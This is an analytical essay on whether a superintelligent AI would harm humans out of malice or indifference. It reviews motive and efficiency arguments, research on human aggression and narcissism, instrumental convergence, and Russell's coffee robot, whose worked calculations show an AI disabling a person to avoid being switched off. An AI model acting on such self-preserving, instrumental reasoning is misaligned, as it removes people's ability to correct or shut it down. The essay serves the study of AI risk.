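# Would an AI be malicious or merely indifferent? The argument that hostility requires fear or inferiority

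## The argument and the rival account

A superintelligence is a machine intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field. People who try to predict how such a machine would treat humans disagree about its motives as well as its abilities. Some argue that it would not attack, because hostility comes from fear or a sense of inferiority, which a superior mind would not have, and because violence is wasteful. Others reply that it could do terrible damage without ill will, by harming people as a means to some goal or as a by-product of pursuing one. If harm does not require hatred, a calm and friendly manner is weak evidence that a machine is safe.

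The question drew wide attention in September 2026. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026) recounts these events in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. He cites a poll of about 2,300 people, dated September 9, in which 64 percent thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. He adds that the polling firm leans Democratic and that critics accuse it of asking leading questions. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball objects that such warnings are years old. He names the philosopher Nick Bostrom's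 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking among their sources.

Franzen believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's survival, and so would not set out to exterminate it. He worries more about humans using AI against each other. In *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, a column from about October 1, the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh suspects that people project their own drives onto machines. Humans evolved under scarcity and tribal competition, he writes, and an artificial mind need not inherit the drives that resulted. He suggests that a far greater intelligence might find violence and domination inefficient or self-defeating, but grants that catastrophe is also possible.

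### The argument in premises

In its full form the reassuring argument runs as follows.

1. Hostility comes from fear or from a sense of inferiority.
2. A superior mind has neither.
3. Violence is wasteful, and a superior mind avoids waste.
4. So a superior mind would not attack us.

The case rests on two separate arguments, one about motive and one about efficiency. The motive argument is that hostility comes only from fear or a sense of inferiority, and the machine would have neither. The efficiency argument is that a calm machine might have something to gain from an attack but would find a more efficient way to get it. Either argument, if sound, would be enough for the conclusion, so a critic has to answer both.

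The motive argument is that hostility requires fear or felt inferiority, and a superior mind would have neither, so it would not be hostile. This is valid as long as "hostility" keeps one meaning. But the first premise is most plausible when "hostility" means hatred, while in the conclusion the word must cover every deliberate attack. If the premise is true only of hatred, it follows only that a superior mind would not hate us. Concluding that we would be safe requires a further premise, that whatever harms us must hate us, which is false because road accidents harm people without hatred.

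Premise 2 also has a weak spot, since a more intelligent mind can still be threatened. A chess grandmaster can fear a mugger, and a machine that outthinks its operators may still run on electricity that they control. Oliver Kornetzke's essay *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence* (2026) starts from this situation, with a superintelligence that realizes humans could shut it down and comes to regard them as a threat, though Kornetzke doubts that extermination would follow. To support the conclusion, the premise has to describe a mind that nobody can endanger, not just a very intelligent one.

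Four claims usually travel together in this debate, and it is possible to accept any one of them and reject the rest.

- Malice comes from insecurity. The Roman philosopher Seneca held this about people when he wrote that all cruelty springs from weakness.
- The wish to dominate comes from evolution. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to it.
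- Violence is inefficient. Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, is among those who hold this.
- Intelligence brings care. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote from a newspaper interview, does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

Different evidence bears on each claim. A confident and unthreatened torturer would count against the insecurity claim but not against the claim about evolution. The efficiency claim depends on what a machine would lose by attacking and what alternatives it has, and these considerations would restrain a machine full of hatred as much as one with no feelings. Care would give a machine a positive reason to protect people, whereas the other three claims imply only that some reason to attack would be missing.

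Everyday versions of the argument tend not to distinguish between these. The blogger William Hertling repeats a mathematician friend's observation that people who see a thuggish-looking stranger approach on a dark street never think, "I hope he's not intelligent." The friend believes that the more intelligent the stranger is, the less of a threat he poses. The example is somewhat persuasive, but it doesn't explain why the clever stranger is safer. He might feel secure, have better ways to earn money, or have a conscience. He is also a human with the same needs as his potential victim and the same police to worry about, which nobody can assume of a machine.

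Kornetzke's version of the efficiency claim is more careful, and it shows the claim's limits. He lists alternatives a superintelligence would have to exterminating people, such as negotiating with them, deterring them, isolating itself, or leaving for the resources of the solar system. His list also includes manipulating humanity and making itself impossible to control. Most people would want to prevent those last two even though they involve no violence.

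### The rival account

The best-known statement of the opposing view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," he wrote in 2008, adding that human bodies consist of atoms the AI can use for something else. He accepts the reassuring side's point about hatred but denies that it makes people safe. Hawking drew the same contrast in 2015, when he answered questions from the public online. He said the real risk with AI "isn't malice but competence". A superintelligent system would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals did not match their own. Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* also dismisses as silly the film plot in which a machine consciousness spontaneously turns evil. The danger it describes is a machine that becomes very good at achieving something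 other than what people want.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 8, 2026) is a long treatment of the subject. It discusses whether AI will hate humanity under the heading "The Wrong Question". When a system plans, negotiates and works at a task over many steps, observers easily start talking about ambition, fear or resentment, which makes the danger seem to depend on whether the machine develops human-like hostility. The paper rejects this in its first logical formula, which is that catastrophic behavior does not imply malevolent intention. The motive argument needs that implication to hold to get from "it would not hate us" to "we would be safe". The Sienickis would rather ask which objectives a system pursues, which actions are open to it, how reliable its evaluation is and what chances people have to intervene.

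In the rival account, an AI could cause harm without malevolence, depending on its objective and surroundings, but it does not follow that every capable AI will seek power or resist its operators. Its proponents also point out that much AI-related harm does not require a wayward machine, because a human user can supply the harmful aim or a careless organization can fail to prevent an accident. The rival account therefore refutes the step from "no hatred" to "no harm", but it does not establish how likely harm is.

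### Kinds of harm

Much of the confusion comes from using one word, usually "evil" or "hostile", for several different things. Five terms keep them apart.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malice | Wanting another's harm for its own sake | A man scratches his neighbor's car because he enjoys seeing the neighbor upset |
| Hostility | Acting against another on purpose, from whatever motive | A tenant sues her landlord, whether out of anger or to recover a deposit |
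| Indifference | Giving another's welfare no weight, for or against | A shopper buys a shirt without a thought for the people who sewed it |
| Instrumental harm | Harming another on purpose because the harm serves some other goal | A burglar poisons a guard dog to reach a safe |
| Side-effect harm | Causing harm that serves no purpose of one's own and that one does not trouble to avoid | A building crew bulldozes the ant colony under its site |

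Malice and indifference are attitudes, and an agent can't hold both toward the same person's welfare, because malice gives that welfare negative weight and indifference gives it none. Instrumental harm and side-effect harm describe how the damage relates to the agent's goals. Hostility includes instrumental harm and malice that is acted on, but not side-effect harm, because a building crew that destroys an anthill is not acting against the ants.

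A burglar who kills a dog may like dogs. Similarly, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that builders destroy ant colonies because they are more powerful than ants and have different values, not because they hate them. An AI that isn't malicious could therefore still be harmful. So could one that isn't indifferent, just as a general who sincerely regrets civilian deaths may still order the bombing if he gives the objective more weight.

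The two kinds of harm without malice also call for different remedies. If the harm is a side effect, the agent has no stake in it and will accept any alternative that serves its goal equally well. A crew with a second site just as good has no reason to insist on the one with the ants. If the harm is a means, an agent blocked from inflicting it one way has a reason to look for another. Franzen's reassurance that a powerful AI would not exterminate people deliberately applies to malice and instrumental harm. It does not by itself rule out unintended harm, though he thinks humanity would have ways to fight back in any case.

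### Goals and intelligence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to get something else. Swoboda and colleagues explain that instrumental goals have no value on their own. If someone is saving money for a trip to Japan, the trip is a final goal (or something closer to one) and the money is an instrumental goal. They would stop caring about the money if the trip became free.

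The rival account combines this distinction with two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom put it forward in "The Superintelligent Will", but the idea already appears in his 2003 paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence". He wrote there that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning, but that it would be up to the designers to specify its original motivations. An agent can fully understand what people value and why without valuing it too, much as an anthropologist can describe a religion in detail without joining it.

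The thesis is about what is possible, so it rules out only the strong form of the claim about care, that sufficient intelligence guarantees good values. It does not imply that intelligent machines will usually have bad goals, or that training will fail to give them good ones. A weaker form, that intelligence tends to bring care in the machines people actually build, could still be true, but assessing it requires a different kind of evidence. People still dispute the thesis itself. In *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, Liron Shapira debated it with Craig Kaplan, a designer of AI systems, and they disagreed about whether intelligence makes an AI more thoughtful. By Shapira's account, they did not reach much consensus.

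Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give reasons for the same instrumental goals. A chemist, a novelist and a smuggler have different aims, but they all want to stay alive and can all use money. Swoboda and colleagues list four such goals for an AI: self-preservation, more resources, better cognitive abilities, and keeping its present goals intact. Self-preservation bears directly on the premise about fear, because a machine that protects itself may seem afraid when it may only have worked out that it cannot finish its task if someone switches it off.

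Sienicki and Sienicki put this reasoning into a formula. Let U assign a value to each possible course of events, and let V(π) be the expected value of U if the system follows policy π, given everything that has happened so far. The system's criterion favors staying in operation when

V(continue) > V(stop).

Neither side of the inequality contains a term for fear or for dislike of the person who can shut the program down. Suppose a hypothetical scheduling program's only measure of success is whether a parcel arrives. If the parcel arrives with probability 0.95 when the program keeps running and never arrives if it is shut down, the inequality favors continuing. If a backup program would deliver the parcel with probability 0.97 once the original stops, the inequality reverses, and the original program has a reason to accept shutdown, even though its goal is the same.

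The authors themselves point out that this depends on circumstances. Continued operation has no value if the task is complete, if another system can take over, or if the objective itself gives proper weight to authorized interruption. The same is true of resources. The authors show that adding options can never lower the best result an agent could achieve, provided the new options have no downside and the old ones remain as good as before. But acquiring real resources usually has downsides, since it takes time and may provoke opposition, and an agent has to take these into account. The claim that violence is wasteful amounts to the claim that, for a capable agent, the downsides of an attack would always outweigh the gains. The formula allows that result but does not guarantee it.

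A second limit is that V describes an idealized criterion, which a trained system may not follow. Training a model with a reward does not by itself produce a model that tries to maximize that reward once it is in use. The Sienickis therefore treat it as an empirical question whether a given system recognizes the incentive, acts on it, and succeeds. Even showing that a system prefers to stay in operation would not show that it would resist shutdown, because it would also need some means to resist.

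Self-preservation could also arise without planning. In *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, the sociologist Ellis Cashmore (2026) agrees that people wrongly attribute human emotions and drives to machines. But he says that a life form can survive without consciously wanting to, and that an unfeeling AI system that modified its own code to compete for resources could develop tendencies toward self-preservation. If he is right, the claim that AI lacks dangerous drives because it never evolved holds only as long as nothing like natural selection acts on it.

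### How often people use each argument

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) counted the arguments that experts give about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of interviews, many of them with scientists and technologists, from its start in April 2018 to March 2026. Language models extracted each guest's "reasoning chains", each consisting of a conclusion and the stated and unstated premises that support it. The researchers found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. They then grouped the chains that rely on the same causal story, and five of those groups concern an AI's motives.

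| Line of reasoning | Side | Chains | Speakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A superintelligence with misaligned goals displaces or eliminates humanity | Pessimistic | 14 | 12 |
| AI or robots become hostile and rise against their makers | Pessimistic | 4 | 4 |
| AI did not evolve and so lacks the drives that would motivate a threat | Optimistic | 6 | 5 |
| Genuine intelligence rules out single-minded catastrophic goals | Optimistic | 4 | 4 |
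| AI's indifference or curiosity protects humanity | Optimistic | 3 | 3 |

Pessimists on the podcast describe misaligned goals more than three times as often as a hostile uprising. An optimist who shows that machines would not hate people has therefore answered only the less common scenario. Among the optimists, the argument from evolution is the most common in this group. None of the 38 optimistic arguments in the full catalogue traces malice to insecurity, and none relies mainly on violence being wasteful. The closest to the insecurity claim is one speaker's view that warnings about AI come from the status anxiety of prominent men in science.

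The three speakers in the last row of the table start from the same premise as the rival account but draw the opposite conclusion. They expect advanced AIs to lose interest in humans, turn to one another and leave people in peace, while Yudkowsky expects indifference to be fatal. They differ on whether the machines' projects would need anything that people also need, such as land, energy or, in Yudkowsky's example, atoms.

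These counts are small and come from the guests of a single podcast, so they are weak evidence of how common each argument is among the public, where the insecurity claim may well be more popular. The extraction seems sound, since two human reviewers checked 200 chains, found no invented content, and had no reservations about 196.

Koçak and colleagues also looked for where opposing chains diverge and for the root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers resolved all the others. On existential risk, 40 percent of the root disagreements were about what causes what, 26 percent were about forecasts, and only 11 percent were about values. Optimists and pessimists mostly agree that extinction would be terrible but disagree about what would cause it, and cases can help settle that kind of dispute.

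### Three questions for every case

Cases relevant to the dispute include human cruelty, how humans treat other species, and the July 2026 attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The same three questions apply to each.

1. Was the agent threatened or inferior? The insecurity claim predicts that it was. Serious, deliberate harm by an agent that was neither would count against the claim.
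2. Was the harm wanted for itself, used as a means, or a side effect? Only harm wanted for itself is malice. The more often the answer is one of the others, the less comfort there is in a machine that bears no grudge.
3. Would a more capable agent have done less harm? The claims about waste and about care both predict that it would. Nobody can observe the answer directly, since it concerns an agent that was not there, but it is sometimes possible to compare stronger and weaker agents in similar situations. Capability can also work in both directions within a single case, by opening a peaceful way to the goal and by making the violent way cheaper.

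## Human cruelty: does it come from fear or inferiority?

The first premise of the reassuring argument, that hostility comes from fear or a sense of inferiority, began as a claim about people, and humans are the only species for which there is much evidence about it. Seneca gives an early version in *On the Happy Life*, where he remarks that cruelty comes from weakness. He says this in passing while describing the happy person, who has put away whatever frightens or irritates him and so has a mind both great and gentle. Seneca uses the remark to explain why greatness and gentleness go together, and does not defend it further there.

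In *On Anger*, Seneca discusses tyrants such as Phalaris, who killed people who had done them no wrong and enjoyed it. These cases seem to contradict the idea that cruelty comes from fear or inferiority. Seneca thinks such cruelty starts as anger and becomes a habit once repetition has driven out mercy. That may explain how a tyrant became cruel, but it does not imply that he is afraid or feels inferior when he kills.

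In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes named competition, diffidence and glory as the three principal causes of quarrel. Competition makes men attack for gain, diffidence for safety and glory for reputation. By diffidence he meant fearful distrust of other people, so only one of his three causes is fear. A man who attacks for gain wants his neighbor's land or cattle and need not fear the neighbor. Hobbes adds that men who want the same thing are mostly trying to preserve themselves, but sometimes want only their own "delectation", or pleasure.

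Glory is harder to classify. It leads men to fight over what Hobbes calls trifles, such as a word, a smile or a different opinion, because they take these as signs that someone undervalues them. Hobbes writes that every man wants his companion to value him as highly as he values himself, and that he tries to extort a higher value from those who show him contempt by harming them. Such a man is reacting to a challenge to his high opinion of himself, not to a belief that he is inferior.

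### Low self-esteem or wounded pride?

Many psychologists and criminologists used to assume that low self-esteem causes violence, a view close to Seneca's. In *Relation of Threatened Egotism to Violence and Aggression*, Baumeister, Smart and Boden (1996) reviewed research from several disciplines and rejected this assumption. They use "self-esteem" to mean any favorable overall opinion of oneself, accurate or not, so the term includes arrogance and conceit.

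The evidence for the older view was thin. The reviewers repeatedly found researchers who described violent people as arrogant and then added that they must have low self-esteem. The psychologist Hans Toch, in a classic book on violent men, credited them with a "sense of inadequacy" and with "exaggerated self-esteem" in the same passage. Another study asked abusive mothers whether they wished their child would grow up to be like them, and concluded from their answers to that single question that they had low self-esteem. Doctors or social workers had recently referred these mothers for child abuse, and few people in that position would have felt free to answer yes.

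Baumeister and colleagues proposed that the main cause of violence is "threatened egotism", a favorable view of oneself that some person or event contradicts. Someone who receives an unflattering judgment can accept it, lower their opinion of themselves and feel sad, which rarely leads to violence. Or they can reject it, keep their high opinion and get angry at whoever made the judgment. By this account, people with inflated or unstable views of themselves are the most likely to become violent. A man who believes he is in the top tenth at something can take offense at being told he is above average, while a more modest man would take it as praise.

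Research on envy fits this account and poses a problem for the premise. Envy is a natural place to look for hostility that comes from inferiority, since the envious person lacks something that someone else has. In a 1994 study that the reviewers cite, envy led to hostility only in people who still thought they deserved the advantage themselves, and not in those who accepted that they were inferior.

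The reviewers found a similar pattern in groups. The Ku Klux Klan arose after the American Civil War, when white Southerners who believed in their own supremacy had lost to an enemy they despised and faced a government that meant to make Black people their equals. The early Klan attacked Black people whose status was rising and whites who treated Black people as equals. The psychologist Ervin Staub studied four genocides and found that the perpetrators of each believed strongly in their own superiority and had suffered some blow to it.

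Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence has limits. Few studies had measured people's self-appraisals first and then followed them to see who became violent, so they had to piece together historical, clinical and laboratory work of uneven quality. They did not offer a general theory of violence, and they assumed that many aggressive acts have little to do with self-esteem. They also did not claim that high self-esteem makes people violent, since most people who think well of themselves are not violent.

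### The noise experiments

Bushman and Baumeister (1998) tested the rival views directly in two laboratory experiments, reported in *Threatened Egotism, Narcissism, Self-Esteem, and Direct and Displaced Aggression*. They measured self-esteem and narcissism in psychology students. For the 40-item narcissism questionnaire, students said whether they agreed with statements such as "If I ruled the world it would be a much better place".

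In the first experiment, with a final sample of 260 students, each participant wrote a paragraph about abortion. An experimenter returned it with comments supposedly written by another student, who did not exist. A coin toss decided whether the participant got low marks and the remark "This is one of the worst essays I have read!" or high marks and "No suggestions, great essay!" The participants then played a reaction-time game, supposedly against the same student, in which the slower player on each trial would hear a blast of noise. Before the first trial, they chose how loud the opponent's blast would be, from 60 to 105 decibels, or no noise at all. They also controlled how long it lasted. The researchers combined loudness and duration into one measure of aggression.

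Insulted students were more aggressive than praised ones, and narcissists were more aggressive than other people. Narcissism was also more strongly correlated with aggression among insulted students (0.37, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) than among praised students (0.18). Self-esteem had no detectable effect, but this is weak evidence because the students had filled in the self-esteem questionnaire weeks earlier and their answers to its items correlated only weakly with one another.

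The second experiment, with 280 students, used a better self-esteem questionnaire and gave it in the same session. It also randomly assigned students to play the game against either the student who had judged their essay or someone new. Self-esteem again made no difference. Among insulted students, narcissism correlated with aggression toward the critic (0.25) but not significantly with aggression toward the newcomer. The more threatening the narcissists found the criticism, the more noise they set. But the three-way interaction Bushman and Baumeister had predicted between insult, target and narcissism fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and praised narcissists were no longer more aggressive than others.

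Bushman and Baumeister concluded that people who passionately want to see themselves as superior are more dangerous than people who simply believe they are. Some people who think well of themselves brush off criticism. A superior AI would presumably resemble them, so the finding does less damage than it first seems to the argument that hostility requires fear or inferiority.

### Evidence for the older view

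Baumeister, Bushman and Keith Campbell (2000), in *Self-Esteem, Narcissism, and Aggression*, called the view that low self-esteem causes aggression obsolete. Donnellan, Trzesniewski and colleagues (2005), in *Low Self-Esteem Is Related to Aggression, Antisocial Behavior, and Delinquency*, disagreed and reported three studies of behavior outside the laboratory.

| Participants | Measure of behavior | Correlation with self-esteem |
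| --- | --- | --- |
| 292 Californians aged 11 and 14 | Their own reports of delinquent acts | −0.29 to −0.39 |
| About 830 New Zealanders at ages 11 and 13 | Reports by parents and teachers of antisocial behavior | −0.16 to −0.27 |
| 3,143 American undergraduates | A questionnaire on their own aggression | −0.30 |

A negative correlation here means people with lower self-esteem behaved worse. In the Californian sample, the correlation held when the researchers looked only at fighting and beating people up, and when a teacher rather than the child rated the child's self-esteem. Supportive parenting and school achievement explained only part of it. In the New Zealand sample, children with low self-esteem at 11 tended to behave worse at 13, even after the researchers allowed for their behavior at 11. The link from bad behavior at 11 to low self-esteem at 13 was weaker and not statistically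 significant. Donnellan and colleagues still hesitated to say that low self-esteem causes bad behavior, because the effect was small and they had not run an experiment.

These results and those of the noise experiments can both be true, because a person can dislike himself and still care intensely about being superior, and because retaliating against a rude stranger in a game is different from getting into fights over several years. The undergraduates with more narcissism also reported more aggression, and the effect of self-esteem was independent of narcissism. The 2005 studies do rule out saying confidently that feeling inferior has nothing to do with aggression. But even the correlation of −0.30 among the undergraduates accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in aggression between people, far less than we would expect if hostility required a sense of inferiority.

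The largest body of evidence concerns narcissism. Kjærvik and Bushman (2021), in *The link between narcissism and aggression*, combined 437 independent studies with 123,043 participants. Narcissism correlated with aggression at 0.26 and with violence at 0.23. The correlation with aggression was 0.29 with provocation and 0.12 without it. Ohio State University's *Narcissism linked to aggression in review of 437 studies* (2021) adds that the link held even within the normal range of narcissism, so it does not depend on people with a disorder.

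The smaller correlation, 0.12, matters most here because it suggests that people with a grand view of themselves are slightly more aggressive even when nobody has insulted them. In a popular article, Kjærvik writes that narcissists don't need provocation to attack. Ohio State University's *Research Shows A Link Between Narcissism, Aggression* reports that the combined studies also linked narcissism to aggression against innocent targets. The 1998 experiment had found no such link. Still, the correlation is weak, and participants who weren't insulted during an experiment may have arrived with an old grievance.

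### Aggression for gain

All of this research mainly concerns reactive aggression, which responds to a threat or an insult. Psychologists distinguish it from proactive aggression, which the aggressor plans in order to gain something. A boy who punches a classmate for tripping him shows the first kind, and a boy who threatens younger children for their lunch money shows the second. The students in the noise experiments were mostly in the first boy's position. Half of them had just read an insult, and a louder blast did not help them win, so experiments of this kind provide very little evidence about proactive aggression.

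Researchers disagree about whether the two kinds can be separated. In 2001 Bushman and the psychologist Craig Anderson argued for giving up the closely related distinction between hostile and instrumental aggression. They pointed out that many acts have mixed motives, and that aggression out of anger isn't always impulsive, nor is aggression for gain always planned. A man can plan a revenge killing for months, and a practiced mugger can hit someone almost without thinking. Children who score high on one kind also tend to score high on the other. Defenders of the distinction reply that the two have different correlates. Reactively aggressive children are quick to read hostile intent into an accident such as a spilled drink, while proactively aggressive children expect aggression to get them what they want.

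The premise that hostility requires fear or inferiority is false if the prospect of gain is sometimes enough to motivate aggression without fear or wounded pride. This is so even if hardly any aggressive act has a single motive. A professional killer who feels nothing about his victim would be a counterexample, whatever he feels on other occasions.

Baumeister extended his account in a 1997 book on evil, which traces human cruelty to four causes that differ in the purpose of the harm.

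| Root | Example | Purpose of the harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain | A hired killer shoots a stranger for a fee | A means to money |
| Threatened egotism | A man beats up someone who called him stupid | Punishing the insult and restoring his standing |
| Idealism | An inquisitor has a heretic burned to protect other people's souls | A means to what he regards as good |
| Sadism | A torturer carries on after the prisoner has told him everything | Wanted for itself |

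The premise that hostility requires fear or inferiority fits threatened egotism best, provided that wounded pride counts as insecurity. It does not fit cruelty committed for gain. Idealists may well feel threatened, as many persecutors have, but an inquisitor can be entirely sure of his own worth and his cause, and that certainty makes it easier for him to go on. Baumeister explained sadism mainly by habit, although it looks like the most promising case for Seneca. On his account, hurting someone distresses most people, and a pleasant relief follows. With repetition, the distress fades and the pleasure grows. A torturer might therefore come to enjoy his work without ever having felt inferior to his victims.

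Only sadism is plainly malice, although revenge can come close. Baumeister thought sadism was a much less common cause of cruelty than the other causes he identified. So even among humans, who are capable of hatred, a good deal of deliberate harm is instrumental.

The premise may cover most human violence, though nobody has a count. Baumeister and colleagues believe that only a minority of violence is a rational attempt to win or protect material rewards. They point out that wars hurt both sides, most crimes bring in little money and torture rarely produces accurate information. This helps the premise, since it leaves plenty of room for pride and fear as motives. But it counts against the claim that intelligent agents avoid violence because it is wasteful, since humans are the most intelligent species known and evidently commit a great deal of wasteful violence.

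The evidence on whether less capable people are more violent is mixed. Criminologists have long found that people with lower intelligence test scores commit somewhat more crime, which suggests that ability helps people find better options. But Baumeister and colleagues describe a study of American neo-Nazi skinheads in which the violent members had more education and higher career ambitions than the nonviolent ones. In the genocides Staub studied, the people responsible for the killing belonged to a privileged and respected elite, such as the SS in Germany. Ability may make people less likely to turn to violence but enable those who do to kill on a much larger scale.

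### Is wounded pride a form of insecurity?

A defender of the premise can fairly reply to most of the evidence about egotism that pride is insecure if an insult can wound it. A man who attacks his critic may call himself superior, but if he were sure of it, he would have laughed. On this reading, the narcissism studies support Seneca.

Some evidence supports this reply. Bushman and Baumeister cite work by the psychologist Michael Kernis and his colleagues, who measured the level of people's self-esteem and how much it fluctuated from day to day. People with high but unstable self-esteem reported the strongest tendencies to anger and hostility, while those with high and stable self-esteem reported the weakest. Staub also wrote that a group's sense of superiority is especially dangerous when combined with underlying self-doubt, which the group often does not acknowledge.

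Baumeister and colleagues consider the idea that aggressors hide low self-esteem beneath a show of confidence. They object that people who openly have low self-esteem are generally less violent than others, so if only hidden low self-esteem leads to violence, the show of confidence makes the difference. They also cite a researcher who lived among gangs for more than a decade, came to know hundreds of members and denied that they secretly loathed themselves. These objections work against the claim that aggressors secretly loathe themselves, but less well against the milder claim that their high opinion of themselves is fragile. Baumeister and colleagues themselves expect unstable and uncertain egotism to be the most violent kind.

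The milder claim can be tested as long as researchers can identify who is insecure before anyone attacks. Kernis's measure does this, and the hypothesis would have failed if people with steady self-esteem had turned out to be the angriest. The claim stops being testable when the attack itself is used as evidence of insecurity. A violent man is then assumed to have been insecure because he was violent, and his calm and confidence are taken to show how well he hid it. Baumeister and colleagues make this criticism of the version in which the insecurity is hidden.

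Stretching the word "insecure" also weakens the second premise, that a superior mind has no fear or sense of inferiority. A defender might say that the hired killer is insecure too, because he wants money and fears going without it. That protects the first premise, but it makes anyone with an unmet want insecure. A superior mind would then have to want nothing it does not already have, and hardly any agent with a goal is like that. A narrower meaning would give more reason to think that a machine would be free of insecurity, but the first premise would then leave out more human hostility.

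### From people to other minds

Even a perfect finding about people would be limited evidence about other kinds of minds. The studies compare humans with one another, so they cannot vary the many things humans have in common. Humans live among rivals of roughly equal strength, depend on one another's good opinion, and may have inherited a drive for status from ancestors who fought over rank, although Baumeister and colleagues call their own comparison with pack animals speculative. A mind with no concern for its standing would have no pride to wound, so the evidence on threatened egotism is no reason to expect a machine to lash out when insulted.

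The same limit applies to the reassuring side. Even if every violent person who ever lived had been afraid or insecure, observing more humans could not show whether hostility requires insecurity in any possible mind or whether insecurity is only the usual trigger in humans. But one unafraid, self-satisfied person who kills a stranger for money is enough to refute the claim that all hostility requires fear or inferiority. Such people may be rare, but we cannot infer from this how common similar machines would be, since the killer acts on a goal and an opportunity to advance it.

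## The coffee robot: harm without any emotion

A hired killer shows that the prospect of gain can motivate an attack, but he is human, and his greed may come from an evolved drive. Some scientists argue that because an AI has no evolutionary past, it has no drive to survive or dominate and no reason of its own to attack anyone. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered them in 2019 with an imaginary robot that has no drives, only the goal of fetching a cup of coffee.

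### Intelligence without ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker has made this case since at least 2016, when Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* quoted his complaint that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He explained his reasoning more fully in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). Intelligence, he writes, is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans use their intelligence to beat rivals and amass resources because their brains evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. Pinker sees no reason to expect machines to combine intelligence with those goals.

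Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun make the argument from evolution in a 2019 Scientific American article. They compare intelligence to horns, which are useful in a fight but do not make an animal want to dominate. They also note that intelligent animals vary in how much they compete for rank. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. Zador and LeCun conclude that the pursuit of dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

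The elephants are decent evidence that a mind can be intelligent without wanting to dominate, but weaker evidence that a machine would have no interest in surviving. Evolution gave animals a survival instinct, and something else might give a machine a reason to protect itself.

Pinker, Zador and LeCun accept that intelligence does not determine an agent's goals. Their opponents start from the same idea, which they call the orthogonality thesis. The three writers infer from it that a machine will have only the goals people give it. Their opponents more or less agree, and ask what a machine would have reason to do once it has a goal.

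### Russell's example

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where several prominent AI researchers argued about it in the comments. A reader later collected the comments as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Elliot Olds objected that an AI whose goal was to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, since it can't trade while it is off. Russell made the same point with a much simpler case.

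Russell used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses actions, each action leads to new states with fixed probabilities, and some states give a reward. The robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. There is some probability, however small, that a person will switch the robot off before it does so, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell observed that the best policy necessarily includes pressing the button, with "no hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions" in the model.

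Russell gave no numbers, but suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and everything else is worth 0. Suppose also that there is a 0.01 probability that the person switches the robot off before it gets the coffee.

- Leaving the person alone is worth 0.99 × 1 = 0.99.
- Disabling the person is worth 1 × 1 = 1.

The robot disables a person to gain a hundredth of a cup of coffee, because nothing in its objective counts against doing so. This is instrumental harm without malice. The person does threaten the robot, because they might switch it off, so a defender of the insecurity claim could say the case fits. But the robot feels no fear and has no opinion of itself, so calling it insecure would stretch the word as far as calling the hired killer insecure.

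Zador objected that Russell had simply assumed that disabling the person was the best solution. Unless the robot is omnipotent, killing people is risky for it because they will retaliate, and they might also build "protector robots" at least as well armed as the coffee robot. Suppose that disabling the person leads to retaliation that stops the task with probability r. Attacking is then worth 1 − r, and the robot does it only if

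1 − r > 0.99, which means r < 0.01.

Even a 2 percent chance of retaliation would make the robot leave the person alone. More generally, the robot attacks only if attacking is less likely to stop the task than leaving the person alone is.

Russell replied that he had said what was optimal in the model as he defined it, and that changing the model doesn't refute the result. His example does disprove the general claim that a machine without hostile drives has no reason to attack, since one consistent counterexample is enough. But it doesn't show how often real machines would be in the robot's position, which is what Zador was asking.

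### Longer tasks and penalties for harm

The result for a single cup depends on the task being so short. LeCun pointed out in the same thread that the robot's interest in self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and the calculation bears him out. (Bostrom raised a complication in *Superintelligence*, which is that a machine that can never be completely certain it has finished may find some value in staying on to check.)

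Now suppose the robot's job is to bring one cup every day, and each day there is a 1% chance that the person switches it off for good before it delivers. If the robot leaves the person alone, it will deliver about 99 cups on average over a thousand days. If it disables the person on the first day and nobody retaliates, it will deliver all 1,000.

| Length of the task | Expected cups if it leaves the person alone | Cups if it disables the person without retaliation | The robot attacks if the chance of retaliation is below |
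| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One cup | 0.99 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 days | About 63 | 100 | About 37% |
| 1,000 days | About 99 | 1,000 | About 90% |

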